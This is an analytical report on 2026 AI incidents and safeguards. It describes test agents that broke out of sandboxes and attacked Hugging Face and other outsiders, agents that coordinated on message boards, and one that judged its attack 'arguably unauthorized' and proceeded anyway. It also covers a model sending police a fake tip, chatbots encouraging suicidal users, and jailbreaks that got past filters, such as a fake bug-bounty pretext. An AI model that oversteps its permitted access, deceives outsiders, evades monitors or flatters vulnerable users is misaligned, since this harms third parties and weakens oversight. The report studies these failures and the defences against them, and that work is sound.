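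OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the barrier was real, but it was safe only if the models inside couldn't exploit the package manager. OpenAI had to assume they couldn't, which is awkward because ExploitGym is meant to find out how good a model is at exploiting software.

OpenAI also assumed that each agent worked alone. Once agents could exchange messages, an agent stuck on one task could use what hundreds of others had found, so an estimate of what one agent could do in a single run was too low. AISI saw this on a smaller scale when one of its agents left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and followed them.

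AISI's sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. Outsiders had no such barrier, and their safety depended on the expectation that a model with alignment training wouldn't attack strangers. In this report's terms, that is alignment rather than control. AISI writes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

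### Were these security failures or misalignment?

Many people in computer security think the incidents show carelessness. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says the Hugging Face breach is more about containment than about the attacker, and argues that fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

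Much evidence supports this view. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise believes none of its four cases would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended.

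Many AI safety researchers conclude instead that the models did things their developers plainly didn't want, sometimes after writing that they shouldn't. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. Another held back until a different agent wrote "GO" on the message board, then treated this as permission. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and left. The barrier was equally weak for all of them, so its weakness can't explain why they acted differently.

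Anthropic changed its mind about how to explain its cases. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had tested that explanation by restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points and changing the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

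Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also regrets making strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model had written. Readers of the PocketOS agent's "confession" could have made the same mistake.

Comparisons between models also suggest that the fault lies partly in the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 AISI runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. All the models had the same access to the internet. But the numbers are small, and some of the weaker models may have behaved well only because they couldn't do otherwise. Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured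 test is better evidence. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

None of this amounts to scheming, the behaviour that Redwood worries about most. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything in its four cases, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. The tests had also told the models to attack something. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This change takes little effort, but it works partly through written instructions, which don't guarantee anything. But the Philadelphia case shows that a model can deceive an outsider even on a task that has nothing to do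 with attacking anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a position between the two communities. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that these are primarily security incidents. But they think 30-year-old methods are not enough, and they regard control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that needs new research, usable tools and companies organised so that people use those tools. They expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with models' capabilities. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

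Kapoor and Narayanan seem to be right about what would have stopped these particular incidents. Closing Anthropic's open connection and running monitors that OpenAI already had did not require solving alignment. Their preference for control over alignment is harder to establish from the same evidence, because a model's faults can weaken the controls around it. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its old cases, they caught all of them except the Mythos 5 incident. The model had concluded that everything was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably. Still, whether a model tries something harmful and whether it succeeds are less independent than the earlier formula suggests by multiplying them.

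The security view also fits some incidents better than others. Anthropic's models went through a connection that should have been closed, then used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to defeat a barrier the company had tested. Better monitoring would probably have limited the damage, but an ordinary security checklist might not have kept the agents in.

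### Containment without detection

Verma (2026) raises a separate objection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. The companies moved quickly to tighten security after the summer's incidents, but Verma argues that their ability to detect a loss of control, which both containment and control depend on, hasn't kept pace with what the models can do.

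Anthropic's searches give this argument some support. The first search missed a set of test records that included the fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no further cases of similar severity. By contrast, when a reporter asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 July whether its agents might have hacked more systems, he answered, "There could be, yeah" (Fortune (2026)). More incidents did come to light. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an attack on a software repository and an old wiki that agents had used as a meeting place.

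However, much of the behaviour was easy to see once somebody looked. Hugging Face caught the intruders while they were active. Ordinary traffic monitoring was enough to alert AISI. OpenAI's agents discussed what they were doing in plain language, both in their reasoning and on the board. So far the problem has mostly been that nobody was watching, which is easier to fix than behaviour that monitoring can't detect.

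That could change, and the companies' estimates of what their monitors would have caught deserve some caution. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve how well its monitoring recognises this type of behaviour, but a monitor tuned on a known incident will do well on that incident. The Mythos 5 case is more worrying for Verma's reasons, because the record was complete and a monitor's conclusion from it was still wrong.

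Detecting failures matters to the guarantee of isolation. Before July 2026, Anthropic could have said in good faith that its tests were isolated, and no reports of failure would have contradicted it. But the lack of reports was very weak evidence of isolation, because neither Anthropic nor the victims were looking for failures.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped using the model that had led the attack and paused part of its training programme. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also rebuilding its networks so that breaking into one program isn't enough to reach the internet,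 and training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

That last change responds to a pattern in the evidence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI found that some of its own instructions had wrongly led agents to believe no solution existed within the rules. AISI now checks that tasks can be solved as intended, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

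Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made during August, which include more thorough monitoring, hardened test environments and requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, the suspension will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the October cases.

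Suspending internet access is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or on anyone noticing a problem in time, provided someone has checked that the connection is off. But it makes the tests less realistic. Customers use agents on the live web, and if developers never test them there, some kinds of misbehaviour will first appear when customers use them. As a compromise, AISI no longer allows internet access by default in hacking tests, and a team that wants it has to justify it. AISI is also adding finer limits on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

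Outside investigators have also had a limited role. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks and wider access to records and staff. METR would like such inquiries to become routine, with companies logging every incident and the most serious ones investigated in more depth (The Decoder).

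### Who pays when the victim has no contract

A customer harmed by an agent can seek a remedy under the contract or at least take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face's security team had to contain an attack that came from another company's test and reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI's first account lists joint forensic work and access to its models as help for Hugging Face but doesn't mention payment. The open-source maintainer spent time dealing with invented people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Many of these losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, so the victims will probably bear most of them.

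OpenAI was harmed too. It lost research time, and its agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A company therefore has a selfish reason to contain hacking agents, which softens Kind's prediction that deployers will mostly pay for controls that protect themselves. That reason is much weaker for incidents like the false tip, where the only harm to Anthropic was the embarrassment of disclosing it.

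Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would help, but these incidents show that victims often don't know they are victims. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened from Anthropic, which had searched voluntarily. If a company is liable only for what it finds and reports, it can reduce its bills by searching less. Liability would therefore have to come with a duty to keep records and notify victims, along the lines of METR's proposal.

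It is also hard to decide who is responsible. Anthropic trained the models in its four cases, but Irregular built the tests, and the open connection came from a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that statement doesn't cover damages. AISI, a public body, tested models made by two private companies and had their permission to switch off safeguards. The maintainer of an open-source project could reasonably ask all three for compensation, and each would have some grounds for saying that another was responsible.

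## Harm to users who seek it: chatbots and suicidal people

A suicidal person who asks a chatbot for help with ending their life may want its safeguards to fail, whereas Lemkin and Crane would have welcomed any safeguard that kept an agent away from their databases. Kind's table includes this case as harm to the user at the user's direction. Dozens of lawsuits and two California laws now concern this kind of harm.

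### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them, set out the allegations in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The family says ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. They also say it dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*.

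The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Two are for strict liability, which would require the family to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI chose not to intervene in conversations about self-harm with the technology it already uses to block users who seek copyrighted material.

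In a blog post published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", and that it hoped to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. The post left open whether the existing safeguards had contributed to a death.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others under one court and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold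 the company responsible. Google has also been sued. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a suit by a North Carolina couple who say that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter.

### A safeguard that the user may resist

Redwood tests safeguards against an AI that is trying to do harm. When a suicidal person asks a chatbot for harmful help, the chatbot may have no aims of its own, and it is the user who pushes for a harmful answer. This still counts as control because the safeguard has to work while the person it protects is trying to get past it. That person can rephrase a refused request or switch to another company's chatbot, and no single developer can prevent the switch.

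Chatbots' tendency to agree with users makes it harder to protect suicidal people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, explains that developers train models on human feedback, which can make the models favour answers that validate the user. It cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right. The study examined conflicts between people, not suicide, but a chatbot that agrees with a hopeless person could do great damage in the same way.

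The petition that led San Francisco Superior Court to group the cases similarly alleges that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency because the product remembered intimate details, imitated empathy, flattered users and was available at all hours. It also alleges that chatbots fail to detect when a user is ambivalent. If that is right, doing what a suicidal user asks isn't a reliable way of doing what they want, since they may also want somebody to stop them.

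Many of the safeguards are not control in Redwood's strict sense. A refusal that the model learned in training is a form of alignment with its developer, because nothing outside the model enforces it. A limit on session length, or a separate system that spots the danger and hands the conversation to another model, would work even if the first model were willing to help with a suicide.

Developers are trying to guarantee that the chatbot gives no assistance with self-harm and that it offers the person a way to reach human help. A bare refusal meets only the first aim, and may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Doing both does not guarantee that the person will survive, since they may ignore the help.

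Both parts are fairly easy to apply to a single question but become much vaguer over weeks of conversation. Suppose a student asks for statistics on suicide for an essay, mentions a few days later that they aren't sleeping, and then asks whether parents ever recover from losing a child. The student never asks for help with self-harm, but the messages together would worry a friend. The developer has to decide how far back the system should look and how much evidence it needs before it raises a concern.

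Errors also accumulate over a long conversation. If a model gets each reply right 99.9% of the time, the chance that it makes no mistake in 500 replies is 0.999^500, or about 61%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they probably cluster, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. Fewer conversations would then contain mistakes, but those that did would contain more of them. A claim that a chatbot is "99.9% safe" therefore means little unless the developer says whether the figure refers to replies, conversations or people.

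### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people may be in both groups.

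OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, since conversations this rare are hard to measure and its detection system allows some false alarms. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed, and many would presumably have been suicidal without it.

The same publication compares an updated GPT-5 with older models. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations about mental health. Among the 630 replies about suicide and self-harm, the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI puts its latest models' reliability above 95% in a separate set of long conversations, chosen because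 models were likely to fail in them.

The 9% figure comes from deliberately hard test conversations, so it can't be taken as the share of suicidal users who get a bad reply. For ordinary use, OpenAI reports an estimated 65% fall in the rate of unsatisfactory replies, but not the rate itself. Even if only 1% of the 1.2 million people received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

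The improvement is probably real, since the clinicians' assessments, the automated test and the live traffic all indicate one. But OpenAI defined what a good reply was and designed the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which suggests that part of the standard is a matter of judgement. The tests also measured the model's replies, not what happened to the person afterwards. The results are for the October 2025 version of GPT-5, so they may not apply to later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

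### From refusals to alerts

Refusing and pointing the user to a crisis line is the least intrusive measure, because it applies to every user without the company knowing who they are. It depends on the model recognising the danger, so OpenAI added a second step, which Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes. When OpenAI's system detects signs of acute distress, it can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which OpenAI says applies safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

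Age checks allow stricter rules for children, but a teenager can lie about their age or borrow an adult's account. Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and links their own to it. A parent who doesn't know that their child confides in a chatbot has no particular reason to link the accounts.

Alerts bring in someone who can act outside the conversation. A parent or friend who is alerted in time can sit with the person or drive them to a hospital. The chatbot can't, so in Manheim and Homewood's terms, it may do well on coverage and detection and still have almost no means of remediation.

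### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October 2025, was the state's first law on companion chatbots. It defines them by what they can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time, so a general chatbot like ChatGPT probably qualifies. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and most of that law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

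| | SB 243 | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties toward those the company knows are minors | Users under 18 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content, with referral to a crisis service | A crisis protocol for children; if a threat is credible and imminent, a notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
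| Limits on use | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Outside checks | Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 | Independent audits, which large companies must begin by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Lawsuits | Anyone whom a violation injures can claim at least $1,000 per violation | Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue; prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation |

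SB 243 gave companies a reason not to find out users' ages, because its extra duties applied only to users they knew were minors. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine a user's age, normally from a signal provided by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. The time limits stay on if no parent has linked an account, which is a sensible default because it keeps the protection for children whose parents know least.

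The reports that SB 243 requires will be hard to interpret. Companies must state how often they referred users to crisis services, but a low number could mean either that few users were suicidal or that the system missed most of those who were.

In an imminent crisis, California's chatbot law lets a company use the crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The company must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) overstates this requirement when it reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An earlier draft of the law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have required companies to notify a linked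 parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm.

Legislators had also considered a much stricter guarantee. AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. That standard is close to Redwood's because it concerns what the system *can* do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, so a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally does so.

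The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law may leave a gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the reminders to take a break, and sets no separate date for the deletion. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws signed this year, those duties will end six months before the new ones begin. SB 243's crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

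Kind expected controls of this type to come from someone other than the deployer, and the lawsuits and laws mostly fit that expectation. But OpenAI supported Adam's Law and had earlier worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media on a chatbot ballot measure that the two later dropped. A large company may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors.

Overstating a guarantee carries its own legal risks. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. They cite its statements to parents in particular, and allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

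### Autonomy and privacy

An adult can have good reasons to discuss suicide with a chatbot. A novelist may be writing about it, and someone whose brother killed himself may want to understand why. Others confide in a chatbot because it won't call anybody. If it answers every mention of death with a crisis line number, they may stop mentioning it. There is also the principle that adults are entitled to make decisions about their own lives, including ones that horrify other people.

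The privacy objection applies to far more people. To find the 0.15%, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, and age checks affect adults as well as children. An alert can reveal something the user has told nobody else. It could endanger a teenager with a violent parent, so Adam's Law withholds the notice when it would risk serious harm to the child. The company has to judge that risk largely from the child's account.

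Defenders of these measures can answer that minors are not yet entitled to make every decision for themselves, and that parents are normally responsible for them. This argument is persuasive for minors, but only two of the five people whose deaths feature in the petition to group the cases were minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives their ages as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

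For adults, the case for refusing is that a suicidal crisis often passes, so what a person wants during one may not be what they want a week later. Wrongly helping a person in crisis is also a far worse mistake than wrongly refusing a novelist, because nobody can correct it, while the novelist is only annoyed and looks elsewhere.

This reasoning justifies refusals much more easily than alerts. A refusal takes little from an adult, who has no obvious right to a company's help with self-harm. A mistaken alert could make someone lose a job or a friend's trust, and the company can't take it back. It seems reasonable to refuse help with self-harm to everyone and offer them support, but to contact a third party about an adult only if that adult agrees.

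The trusted contacts that OpenAI announced in 2025 offer a way to get that agreement in advance. A user could name a friend while well and allow the company to contact that friend in a crisis, even if the user objects at the time. This earlier consent would answer much of the objection that the alert violates the user's autonomy. However, the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

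## Harm to others that the user intends: one model released with two levels of access

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single AI model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers Anthropic has approved. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone.

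Those safeguards exist because some users want to hurt other people, which is the last of the four cases in Kind's table. A suicidal user and a criminal may both try to get past a filter, but the criminal may have money, colleagues and months to spend on it.

### What Fable and Mythos guarantee

When a filter flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that cybersecurity requests normally go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. This protects outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers somebody wants to attack, by ensuring that the attacker gets little more help from Fable than from the weaker model, which may still give some.

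Anthropic also does not promise that nobody will beat the filters. When it launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it thought it was probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests. It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. That standard is reasonable against a gang that needs to break into hundreds of companies, but weaker against someone who needs only one correct answer about a pathogen.

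With Mythos, the protection of outsiders depends much more on who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work, all of which include Mythos:

| Level | Who can have it | Work it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, without approval | Anyone on a paid plan | General use, including ordinary secure programming | Filters, and 30 days' storage of conversations by default |
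| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity check; no default limit on the number of users |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Evidence of past security work, staff background checks, at most 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | In-depth review together with the US government, at most 25 users |

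Tiered access applies the principle of least privilege to people. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. Biologists apply through a separate programme. When Anthropic first planned biology access in June, it intended to lift the biology filters for those researchers and leave the cybersecurity filters on.

An approved firm also needs separate permission to do security work for its clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet allow products in which those clients can prompt the model themselves. Without this rule, one approved firm could pass its access on to thousands of people nobody has checked.

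Outsiders are safe from misuse of Mythos only if approved customers and their employees are honest and nobody steals a login. Anthropic's rules on passwords and access keys address theft. Honesty is harder to check, because verification establishes a person's identity and past conduct, which are only indirect evidence of what they intend. The requirements for the lowest tier are also fairly light. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID, a description of their security work and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

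### How the filters grew

Anthropic's current safeguards date back to May 2025, when it activated its "AI Safety Level 3" standards alongside Claude Opus 4, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. One standard covered deployment, meaning what users could get the model to do, and the other covered security, including protection against theft of the model's weights. The filters of that period blocked only a small selection of requests related to biological weapons, and even Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had no filter that blocked cyberattacks.

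Anthropic reported an AI-assisted espionage campaign in November 2025. The newsletter TBPN Digest (2026) describes a case in which hackers told Claude that they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays people to find flaws in its software. The lie was a sensible choice because an authorised tester and a malicious hacker type much the same things. Claude refused at first but gave in after repeated prompts. Anthropic then investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

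Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that around 50 organisations had access, all using it for defence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the public could use Fable 5 less than three months after the unveiling, although Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

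Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. They returned on 1 July with a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

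The severity of the bypass is open to dispute. According to the website Anti-Abuse, Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive testing and noted that similar prompts worked on less restricted models, including its own Opus 4.8. If so, an attacker would have gained very little. But the bypass showed that the filter could be evaded, and a 99% success rate against one known technique is weak evidence of success against the next one.

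The episode also bears on Kind's prediction about who will pay for such controls. Anthropic lost its best products for nearly three weeks over a weakness in a filter. A company that expects the government to react like this has a selfish reason to build better filters, even if no victim sues.

### What each layer adds

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse. Refusals need no extra system and work wherever the model runs. But a persistent user can eventually get the model to comply, as the supposed bug-bounty hunters did.

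Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate AI systems that check the user's requests and the model's answers. They may still stop a user who has persuaded the model to help, and checking the answers can catch harmful content that came from an innocent-looking request. In one of Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them.

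Other tests did involve evasion. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for a reward and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief initial testing. One of Anthropic's partners tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because real attackers don't stop after a single request.

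The model and the filter both work from the text of the conversation, so one convincing lie may get past both. Account checks add information from outside the conversation, and forging a business registration takes more effort than writing a false sentence in a prompt. An account check therefore probably adds more protection than another filter of the same kind.

Anthropic stores Fable conversations for 30 days, partly so that it can recognise attacks spread over many requests, each harmless by itself. It can then ban the account. A banned user may open another one, but this is harder if they have to prove who they are.

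These controls all depend on keeping the model's weights secret. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own computers without Anthropic's filters, account checks and bans, and could retrain it until it stopped refusing. A competitor could also copy some of the model's abilities, possibly without its safeguards, through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. Fable 5's filters also check for distillation.

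### Ten real alarms among ten thousand

Because malicious conversations are rare, even a very good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 conversations out of 10 million are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

The filter correctly clears 99.9% of innocent conversations, but only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, so a person it flags is almost certainly innocent.

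If a human reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, checking all of them takes more than 800 hours, and nine or ten will involve real attackers. Someone who reviews 100 alarms a day will come across a real attacker about once every two working weeks, and by then may have stopped reading carefully. If reviewers misjudge just 1% of the innocent conversations and the company bans people based on their decisions, it will ban about 100 innocent customers along with fewer than ten guilty ones.

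Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% finds only half an attacker more, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% removes 9,000 false alarms. A second, more careful check on whatever the first filter flags could do this. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 9 real cases remain among roughly 109 alarms, which one person can read in about nine hours. But the system then misses about one attacker in ten instead of one in twenty. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same lie fools both.

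Reviewing accounts rather than single conversations also helps. If false alarms were random, a customer with 20 conversations would have about a one-in-a-million chance of setting off three or more. But they aren't random, because a professional who tests companies' defences might set off the filter every day and look just like an attacker. Verification removes many of these professionals from the flagged accounts, which makes the remaining dishonest users easier to find.

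Anthropic's real filters fire much more often than the one in the example. At Fable 5's launch, they triggered in at most just under 5% of sessions, or up to 500,000 in 10 million. This figure includes justified blocks (The Hacker News, 2026), but if attackers are even roughly as rare as in the example, nearly all of the blocks hit innocent users. No company could have people review that many. Anthropic's solution is to make the automatic response mild. A wrongly flagged user gets an answer from a weaker model, which is tolerable even at a rate that would be too high for bans.

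### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

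The pause on general release, which depends on the filters, is separate from another decision that Amodei announced on the same day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the weights.

A filter that works as well as it always has can become inadequate as the model behind it grows more capable, because each attack it misses does more damage. Tests of the finished product can hide the increase in capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on dangerous biology tasks than older ones in the same family, because their developers have trained them to refuse or added other safeguards. The overall trend in ability is still upwards.

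Anthropic alone decides what standard its filters must meet and whether they do, so outsiders have to take the pause partly on trust. But the pause is a real commitment, since Amodei describes the delays as costly and Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day.

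During a pause on general release, approved organisations could still receive a new model before the public does, as they did in April, and Anthropic's own staff may have it even earlier. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that the company used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a model that misbehaves unprompted, as several did in that summer's test incidents.

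### Legitimate researchers who are blocked

Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology requests blocked, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from researchers. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it chose to block these requests because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

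In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision by arguing that the public's realistic alternative was to get the weaker Opus in every session instead of 5% of them, not to get Mythos. This is a good argument for most customers, but it is less reassuring to a biologist, whose questions would nearly all have gone to Opus anyway.

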